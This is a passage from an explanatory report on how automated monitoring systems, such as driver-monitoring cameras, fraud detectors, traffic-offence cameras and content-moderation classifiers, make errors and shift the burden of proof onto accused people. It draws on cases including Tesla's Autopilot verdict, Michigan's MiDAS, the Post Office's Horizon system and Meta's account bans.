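The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a camera to make sure that McGee was paying attention. They said it should also have blocked the use of Autopilot on roads like that one and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

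Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that in 2019 camera monitoring was neither customary nor widely available, and that ordinary buyers would not have expected it. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, and according to the brief, no car of that year would have prevented the crash.

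An industry can share a bad practice, which weakens the argument from custom, and this industry had been warned. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find a more effective way than steering force to tell whether drivers were engaged. It is less clear whether a camera would have saved Benavides Leon. Under a rule like Ford's, a driver who bends down for a phone gets no alert for five seconds, and a car at 62 mph travels about 450 feet in that time. A camera would have helped only if McGee had been looking away for longer than the limit, or if an earlier warning had led him to drive differently. The 33% does not show what the jury decided on this point, because it covers all the alleged defects and a claim that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

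In February 2026, trial judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the court that decided *ComTran*. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

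Part of the appeal concerns whether Tesla can owe punitive damages when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for this pro-business group argues that the award has no legal basis for this reason. But a company can be the smaller cause of a death and still have behaved recklessly. Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit, according to Fortune (2025). The appeal court may still decide that the evidence did not support that finding, or that the sum is too high.

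### Tempe: a camera that recorded the driver

The Florida dispute was about a camera the car did not have, but in Tempe, Arizona, a company had a camera pointed at its driver and hardly used the footage.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the collision.

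Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash, but Uber did not. In 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had by then settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Many writers have called her a moral crumple zone, meaning a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over the system. The description fits only in part, since she did control where she looked.

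Uber could also have supervised its safety drivers more closely. A camera inside the car filmed the driver, and the NTSB found that managers could have reviewed the recordings to see whether drivers were watching the road, but rarely did. As with the 40 unopened alerts about the roofer, managers could have found out what was happening with little effort. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice a driver using a phone.

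The NTSB's probable cause began with Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, then listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing causes. Poor supervision of the driver therefore counted as a cause in Tempe but not in the Ford crashes. The cases differ because Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road and could have disciplined or retrained her, while Ford had only sold its drivers a car. But Ford's monitor was running during the journey and could have intervened, whereas Uber's recordings could have helped only if someone had looked at them before the night of the crash.

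### What a monitor has to detect

European requirements for driver monitors now address several of the weaknesses in Ford's. Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, and it extended this to all new cars in July 2026. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The NTSB compared these with the monitor in the two Fords.

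| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's conditions (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not added together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

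The rule on repeated looks is aimed at behaviour like that of the San Antonio driver, who looked away for at least 14 seconds out of 30. The published data do not show whether he watched the road for two unbroken seconds at some point, so it is unclear whether the rule would have produced an alert in time. The rule on phones addresses the kind of use that investigators suspected in Philadelphia.

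The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitors when the NTSB report came out in March 2026. In 2020, the NTSB had asked the regulator to develop one with SAE International, an engineering standards body. The regulator told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest, but said it had the expertise to write a standard alone. It presented early research results that November. The NTSB now recommends that the regulator require monitors that count accumulated glances and can distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

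In the meantime, private organisations test the systems. Since 2024, the IIHS has rated how accurately monitors track the eyes and head, whether they detect a driver holding a phone-sized object, and how easily drivers can trick them, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against other carmakers' systems. The NTSB also considers BlueCruise's camera an improvement on monitoring steering force alone. A buyer could have used the ratings to choose one of the better systems and still had a monitor whose requirements a 0.2-second glance would meet.

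Stricter rules have a drawback that the ratings may not reflect. A monitor that warns after three seconds, or adds up short looks, will also warn more drivers who are checking a mirror or reading a road sign, which could lead to alarm fatigue. In one study of Level 2 cars that require hands on the wheel, drivers already got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. If a warning is easy to dismiss, dismissing it can become routine, so a standard needs to specify both when an alert begins and what the driver must do to end it.

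A standard would also affect who pays after a crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product meets all applicable industry standards, and that Tesla's 2019 car did. If the courts accept this, a demanding standard would protect only the carmakers that meet it. Without one, a carmaker with a weak monitor can more easily claim that it met all applicable standards.

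## False accusations by monitoring systems and the burden of disproving them

The monitors in the two Fords failed to warn drivers who were not watching the road. Monitors also raise false alarms. HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* quotes a driver whose van camera reported stop signs on country dirt roads that had none.

A false alarm about a driver does little harm if somebody looks at the footage and deletes the report. It becomes a punishment when the people who receive it treat it as fact. The driver then has to prove it wrong, often with footage that somebody else holds. We normally expect an accuser to support the accusation. A monitoring system can shift that burden to the accused without anyone deciding to, because acting on an alert takes less effort than checking it.

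### From the alert to the driver's score

Amazon hires small delivery companies, which employ the drivers. Many of their vans carry cameras made by Netradyne. When the software detects an "event", it uploads the footage to a system that both Amazon and the delivery company can open, according to the technology news site Motherboard. Sometimes a robotic voice also says "distracted driving" or "maintain safe distance". Each event counts towards the driver's weekly safety score.

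HotHardware reports that drivers are rated Fantastic, Good, Fair or Poor, and that whether the delivery company gets extra income depends on the ratings of all its drivers. A false alarm can therefore cost the company money and make it think less of a driver who did nothing wrong.

Amazon told the Washington Examiner that a delivery company can appeal an event and have it removed from its scorecard, according to *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*. But the driver depends on the company to make the appeal. One driver told Motherboard that his company had emailed Amazon to ask for the pictures behind its drivers' events and got no reply. Another, in Los Angeles, had tried to contest events without success. A manager with forty drivers may reasonably decide that one event affects the company's rating too little to be worth an appeal, even though it can affect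 the driver's own score much more.

These are a few drivers' accounts from 2021, soon after Amazon introduced the cameras, and the detector may have improved since. Amazon said that accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77% and distracted driving by 75%. The fall in accidents matters most, though without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it the cameras caused. The falls in violations are weaker evidence if the cameras counted the violations, because drivers learn what sets a detector off. Some drivers began stopping twice at junctions, once for the camera and once farther forward, where they could see around the corner.

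Knowing how many contested events Amazon withdraws, and how many events in a random sample are wrong, would help to settle the argument. Neither figure seems to be public.

Amazon runs a milder scheme for the trucking companies that haul its freight. On its page about mileage bonuses for these companies, Amazon says that the dashcam provider will give it only collision data, combined across all of a company's drivers. It promises not to use the data to coach or manage individuals. A false report of a collision is also easier to disprove than a false report of distraction, because the trucking company can show that the truck is undamaged, which is good evidence.

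### What unions have bargained for

Drivers with a union can negotiate over what an alert can be used to prove. The 2023 contract between the parcel company UPS and the Teamsters union states that "Vehicles may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras", but it also sets terms for forward-facing devices that include an inward-facing camera. The socialist news site WSWS, which is hostile to the union's leaders, argues in *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025) that the contract therefore never delivered the ban members were promised.

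UPS may also install sensors that detect distraction without recording video. According to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, the contract prohibits the company from using them to identify, coach or counsel drivers, except during initial training and a 30-day qualification period. The group, which campaigns for reform within the union, says some managers have called drivers into the office over sensor alerts anyway, and it advises those drivers to file a grievance. A driver can win by showing that the manager had no right to use the alert, without having to prove the alert wrong.

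Other clauses offer less protection. Another of the group's articles, *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, describes a term that stops UPS from firing a driver "based solely on technology" but still allows lesser discipline. A manager could also try to get around "solely" by citing a second reason. TForce Freight, a trucking company that UPS used to own, agreed not to install inward-looking cameras or use outward-looking ones for discipline.

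Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Management is installing new cameras in our trucks* suggests that the union first ask for a ban on any discipline based on monitoring data and, if the employer refuses, demand that an eyewitness verify the footage. That would put the burden of proof back on the employer. But since most drivers work alone, it would also make footage from inside the cab nearly useless as evidence, even when it shows a driver who really was texting.

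US labour law gives drivers little help in avoiding the camera itself. In a 2024 case, a driver covered the inward-facing camera during a lunch stop, and a manager texted the driver that this broke company rules. A federal appeals court held that the text was lawful, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Enforcing policy to keep vehicle dashcam on at all times* (2024).

### What arbitrators decide

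When a unionised employer disciplines someone, the union can usually take the case to an arbitrator, and the employer normally has to prove that it had just cause. Even with this burden, employers have won several Canadian rulings.

In June 2025, the food distributor Sysco fired a truck driver in British Columbia for failing to stop at a stop sign in an industrial park, which the truck's cameras had recorded. An arbitrator upheld the dismissal, according to *Safety trumps progressive discipline as arbitrator upholds firing for safety violation* in HRD, a magazine for personnel managers. The article presents the case as a dispute over whether Sysco should have tried a milder penalty first. Another HRD article, *Not everyone wants the latest tech?*, describes an older ruling on cameras in the cabs of concrete trucks. The union argued that the cameras invaded drivers' privacy, and the arbitrator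 decided that an employer with a genuine business interest could justify them.

The outcome of neither dispute seems to have depended on a detector's mistake. An arbitrator can watch a video of a truck rolling past a stop sign, which makes it much stronger evidence than a weekly score made up of events that nobody has reviewed. The rulings show that arbitrators accept in-cab cameras and will uphold severe penalties for what the cameras record, but they give little indication of how a driver would fare against a false "distracted driving" event.

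Drivers who think an alert is wrong have to be careful how they object. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process* describes a driver who had collected rubbish for Waste Management since 1997, in trucks with cameras facing the road and the driver. He refused to take a full part in the company's safety coaching and shouted at managers. The company fired him, and an arbitrator upheld the dismissal. It is safer to attend the coaching and file a grievance afterwards.

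All this assumes that the driver belongs to a union. Most US employers can dismiss a non-union driver for almost any reason, including a mistaken one, so they don't have to prove that the driver broke a rule, and the driver may have nobody to appeal to with evidence that the accusation is false.

### Michigan: when silence counted as fraud

Public agencies have less freedom, because constitutions generally require them to give people notice and a hearing before taking their money. In practice, these requirements can offer little protection, as happened with Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that handled benefit claims and looked for fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

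In Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The system compared what claimants and their employers had reported and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. A woman who earned $6,000 in January, lost her job, and truthfully claimed benefits in February and March would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, and so to have been working while she claimed benefits.

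The system then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If claimants didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

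Each step made the next seem better supported than it was. A discrepancy led to a suspicion, which became a finding when a message went unread. A 2016 state audit concluded that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People can hardly disprove an accusation without knowing which week or employer it concerns.

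The state reviewed a first batch of cases and found that 93% of the computer system's fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The completed review, released later in 2017, allows a comparison with cases in which staff had played some part.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

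The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though part of the difference may be due to the kind of case that reached them. An error rate of 44% is still terrible. Reviewers who have only the computer's suspicion and an unanswered questionnaire have little evidence against the accusation, and will mostly find reasons to agree with it.

The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015. Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, about nine years after some of the claimants were wrongly accused. In November it chose a contractor to replace MiDAS (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

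### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Michigan's claimants did not face such a rule.

The Post Office's Horizon system shows the harm this presumption can do. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, and it recorded transactions in local branches rather than classifying anyone's behaviour. When its figures did not match the cash in the till, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster running the branch of taking the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024,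 according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

In theory, the presumption is easy to overcome. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if the defence can show that the software may not have been working properly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was. But the records that could raise such a doubt belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Subpostmasters could only say that the figures were wrong, which did not distinguish them from someone who had stolen the money.

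Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to put the burden on whoever wanted to use a computer record, requiring them to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, discussed the old rule and the current one in its response to the Ministry of Justice's request for evidence on reform.

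That call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the government that issued it left office in 2026. In September 2026, the ministry's website still listed no outcome, so the presumption apparently still applies.

The Expert Witness Institute reports that the ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. A cab camera produces both. The video of a driver looking down is a recording, but the label "distracted" is the software's interpretation. A court that made this distinction could accept the video as it does now and ask for proof that the labels are reliable. The distinction would not help a driver whose employer kept the label and deleted the video.

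### Traffic cameras with people behind them

Australian states use roadside cameras to catch drivers who hold phones or don't wear seatbelts. The software only selects pictures, and people decide whether to issue a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the 2024 figures for each stage.

| Stage in Queensland, 2024 | Number | Share that went on to the next stage |
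|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Assessments checked by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | about 5% |
| Potential offences checked by two state officials | 137,000 | about 83% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | |

People therefore rejected about 96% of the cases the software selected. Offences are rare, and the state deliberately had the vendor's staff check many cases while the software improved, so this rate doesn't make the software a bad detector. But if Queensland had issued fines based on the software alone, as Michigan did with its fraud findings, about 96% of them would have gone to people against whom the staff saw no adequate case.

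The vendor's staff, who review the pictures first, see about one plausible offence in every 20 and have to stay alert for it. Five in six of the cases the officials see lead to a fine, so they may come to expect the next one to be genuine too, and may approve a picture that the vendor's staff passed on by mistake.

Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* describes a Brisbane driver who was fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap. The pictures showed otherwise, and his phone was in a holder on the windscreen. The authorities withdrew the fine only after a motoring website investigated. In Athens, cameras issued seatbelt fines for empty seats, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026).

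Checking pictures also can't catch errors that arise later. In *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program*, Queensland's transport minister, Bailey (2023), admitted that for nearly two years a design fault in the state's system had given drivers double demerit points for some passenger seatbelt offences, and that a few had wrongly lost their licences. The fault affected 1,842 drivers, according to Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*. Reviewers could have judged all of those pictures correctly without catching the fault.

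### How many fines are wrong?

In their first year, Western Australia's cameras led to fines for 300,000 drivers, according to Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026). In roughly the first six months, the state issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, and 3,381 drivers asked for a review. WhichCar reports that the state cancelled 2,043 fines, 60% of those challenged but only 3.8% of those issued.

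Neither percentage is the error rate. Drivers with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, so 60% is almost certainly too high for fines in general. Officials also said that some cases involved multiple fines, so a cancellation does not always mean that the camera or the reviewer made a mistake. The 3.8% figure leaves out everyone who paid a mistaken fine because paying was easier than challenging it. If one in 20 of the roughly 50,500 unchallenged fines was wrong, that would add about 2,500 mistakes, more than the number of fines the state cancelled. A deployer could estimate how many paid fines were mistaken by having new reviewers check a random sample of them.

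The state government was not worried by the cancellations, as Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, but the opposition was. Freeman (2026), the opposition's spokesperson on road safety, writes in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* that many of the withdrawn fines concerned passengers, including children and people with disabilities, whom the cameras had caught wearing a belt incorrectly. Freeman adds that police prosecutors abandoned hundreds of contested cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction, and that the minister would not say how many. Freeman has a political interest in making the programme look bad, but it is fair to ask what happens to people who had already paid identical fines.

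Once a case reaches court, the prosecution has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt from the picture, a defence lawyer told Carsales. The lawyer's recent clients included people whose wallets, glasses cases and battery packs had been mistaken for phones. In Victoria, the police carry the cost and risk of a contested case, which the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) describes as an incentive to get decisions right. The vendor's staff can reject any unclear picture, and the police issued 188,493 fines from about 31.4 million photographed vehicles. The auditor judged that the checks reduce the risk of wrong fines, but found that the state accepted some of the vendor's performance figures without verifying them.

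These programmes still rely on most people not objecting. A driver who believes a fine of about A$550 is wrong may have to give up a day's work to make the state prove the offence. The police bear the legal burden of proof, but only once the driver contests the fine. Even so, a driver accused of a traffic offence has much more protection than an Amazon driver: a person has checked the picture, the accuser loses if it is unclear, and the judge works for neither side.

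### Do European rights move the burden?

European law gives people several ways to challenge an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that the company must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

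Courts have made it harder for employers to avoid these rules by having a manager approve whatever the software proposes. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in its decisions to cut off several drivers for alleged fraud.

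The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Social media users have similar protections against wrongful bans, but couriers depend on their accounts for income. The directive would probably not cover a driver with an ordinary job at a haulage company, who would have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

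| Right | What the company must do | What the accused person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one's data (GDPR) | Provide a copy, normally within a month | Ask before the footage is deleted |
| Human intervention (GDPR) | Have a person reconsider a solely automated decision | Ask, and argue the case |
| Review (Platform Work Directive) | Reply with adequate reasons within two weeks | Ask, and point out what is wrong |
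| Disclosure (Platform Work Directive) | Hand over relevant evidence if a court orders it | Go to court |

The right of access probably helps most, because it gives drivers the footage that Amazon's drivers said they could not get. But a company that routinely deletes video after a week and keeps the scores for a year may have nothing useful left to send.

None of these rights makes an alert void unless the company proves it. The GDPR comes closest, because it requires a company to be able to demonstrate that the personal data it holds are accurate. A person who disputes their accuracy can also demand that the company restrict their use while it checks. A driver could use this to argue that a contested "distracted" event should not affect their bonus until somebody has watched the video. The argument is promising, but the regulation does not specify who wins if the video is unclear.

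The Platform Work Directive shifts the burden of proof to platforms in disputes over employment status, but not in accusations of misconduct. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A courier whose account a platform suspends over a false fraud alert has no similar presumption to rely on. The courier must receive reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, but can then go two weeks without pay before the platform has to answer a request for review.

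## Automated content moderation and the platform's responsibility

Since the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply, users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms rather than the law.

A social media company writes its own terms of service, builds the system that detects violations, sets the detection thresholds and hears the appeals. On a building site, those jobs fall to a regulator, a vendor, an employer and a judge respectively.

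### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company moderates posts in the EU. Software limits how quickly an account can act, because bots post faster than people. It also compares each picture, video, text or link with a list of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules. Meta usually removes posts that contain identical or nearly identical copies.

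Software that checks posts against a list of banned images repeats any mistake in the list. In 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its decisions, reported that a moderator had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a list. Software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case.

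New material has no match, so a classifier scores it. The platform needs at least two thresholds to separate clear breaches from doubtful ones. It might remove everything that scores above 0.95 and queue everything between 0.70 and 0.95 for a person to review. It can raise the upper threshold to reduce wrongful removals, and move the lower one to suit the number of moderators it is willing to pay. Meta can also show a suspect post to fewer people instead of removing it. Software sorts Meta's review queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to be a breach, so a mild insult with twenty readers may wait a long time.

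Users can appeal when Meta removes their posts, and people who reported a post can appeal when Meta leaves it up. On Facebook and Instagram, half of these appeals end within 0.9 hours.

Before a new classifier goes live, Meta runs it without enforcing its decisions and has people check them. After launch, engineers track how many users appeal and how many win, and may investigate if the numbers look unusual. Appeals are a better check on false alarms than on misses, because a user whose post was removed has more reason to complain than someone who saw a post that breaks the rules. Neither the user who appeals nor the moderator who reviews the appeal can change the classifier's threshold. Meta chose that threshold, as both vendor and deployer, and is responsible for it.

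### How much the software decides, and how often it is wrong

In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts and comments from Facebook in the EU. Software made 81% of those decisions, or 66% excluding spam. The share varies greatly by rule.

| Rule (Facebook, EU, first half of 2025) | Removals | Decided automatically | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
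| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.4 million | 77% | 46% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All removals, including spam and other rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

A classifier can usually detect nudity from the picture alone, while an insult depends on who is speaking to whom. The last column shows that users win appeals most often under the rules that software mostly enforces, but this doesn't mean that software makes more mistakes than people. As with the traffic fines, success rates on appeal are not error rates, and some of the restored posts come from appeals made in an earlier period.

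Meta measures its errors by the share of automated actions that it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Facebook posts alone, Meta reports the rate for each of 24 languages, and it ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The combined figure is probably lower because it also covers things other than posts, including fake accounts that nobody tries to get back. Meta cautions that some restored posts did break a rule and that some mistakes are never found.

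A sample gives a fairer picture. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a sample of removed items and decide which ones broke a rule. By this measure, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in every 11 or 12 was therefore wrong. Meta first released such figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), where it stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items posted that quarter. But if it had wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion items, for example, it would have made 100 million mistakes in three months.

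To measure misses, the EU now requires platforms to report recall, another name for the detection rate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 52%, Instagram 73% and TikTok 94%. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%. Its two figures can both be true if the base rate is low. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the detector misses half of those, it can still get more than 99.9% of posts right. Comparing platforms is riskier, because they almost certainly don't all measure recall the same way. YouTube reported that it caught 0.15% of breaches in users' content.

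The EU's public database of moderation decisions is supposed to show how many are automated. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million entries over six months. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta reports extensive automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual but dated most of them to the day the post appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

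### A father reported to the police

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed a painful swelling in his young son's groin. A nurse asked for photographs ahead of a video consultation, and the doctor who saw them prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later Google closed the account, and he lost his email, his family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in 2022, calling the father Mark.

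The pictures were new, so matching could not have found them. A classifier flagged them, a human reviewer agreed, and Google reported Mark to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal. The San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages and location history under a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had trouble reaching him to tell him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account. It told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness and had found another troubling video, of a child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought he might have filmed his wife and son one morning.

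The human reviewer was no safeguard here because both the reviewer and the classifier had the picture but no information about the nurse. The police cleared Mark because they could see the context of the photographs. Google had his explanation when he appealed, so its failure at that stage is harder to excuse.

US law also makes it safer for a company to over-report. A platform that finds apparent child abuse material must report it or risk a fine, and the law protects it from most claims over a mistaken report. Nobody publishes the number of parents in Mark's position. Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 2,600 of those reports were mistaken.

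### The account bans

From the spring of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had closed their accounts for no reason. In June, Meta admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups. In July, BBC News reported that Instagram had banned some people for child sexual exploitation, then reinstated them after the BBC asked about their cases.

The complaints continued into 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers until Meta closed her accounts, citing fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not appeal again. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of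 them. She provided identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but Meta restored the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

Meta replied that its newest AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. Even if this is accurate, it does not explain why the appeals failed. When Meta announced the new systems in March, it said people would keep a key role in decisions on appeals against closed accounts (Meta, 2026). By June, large language models had taken over about half of all review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). That same month,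 the Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

How quickly a mistake gets fixed seems to depend on who suffers it. Hanson waited a week, only to be refused, but when Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action on 17 October 2026, it restored the account after about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing, and the next day blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles and posts in bursts. Under either explanation, a busy campaign had looked like a bot. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts, and the electoral court threatened the company with daily fines. Meta then listed measures that included human review within two hours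 whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account.

### What is left for the moderators

As software takes over the clear cases, human moderators get the doubtful ones. Meta says it wants to reserve human expertise for the most sensitive and difficult areas. This seems like a better use of people, but it also makes them look worse at their jobs. Suppose a moderator judges 99% of easy posts and 85% of hard ones correctly. If a tenth of the queue is hard, the moderator's overall accuracy is 97.6%. If software handles enough of the easy posts that half the queue is hard, the same moderator's accuracy falls to 92%.

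Platforms hold moderators to accuracy targets. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook expected 98% accuracy from a contractor's site in Tampa, Florida, which was scoring about 92%. Accuracy there meant agreeing with an auditor, so a moderator who was unsure did best by guessing what the auditor would decide.

The same problem affects Meta's claim that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people. The comparison is fair only if both judged the same posts, and Meta has not said publicly whether they did. The 13% is also a relative figure, so if people get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the AI gets 8.7 wrong.

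Each time moderators remove something, they record which rule it broke, and Meta uses those labels to train its classifiers. Human labels are also used to measure precision, with two people sometimes checking the same item and a third settling disagreements. If moderators share a misunderstanding of, say, Maltese slang, the classifier can learn the mistake and be scored as correct when it repeats it. Reviewers' standards can also change, as in late 2025, when nudity appeared to increase on Instagram because Meta had changed how it trains reviewers. Meta has since begun to use AI to help measure how much violating content people see, so similar models may soon both enforce the rules and estimate what they missed.

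Fewer people remain at Meta to notice the AI's mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size and that the AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English. The complaint is credible because Meta's own error rates vary between languages, although staff who fear for their jobs have reason to judge their replacement harshly.

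### Misses under US law

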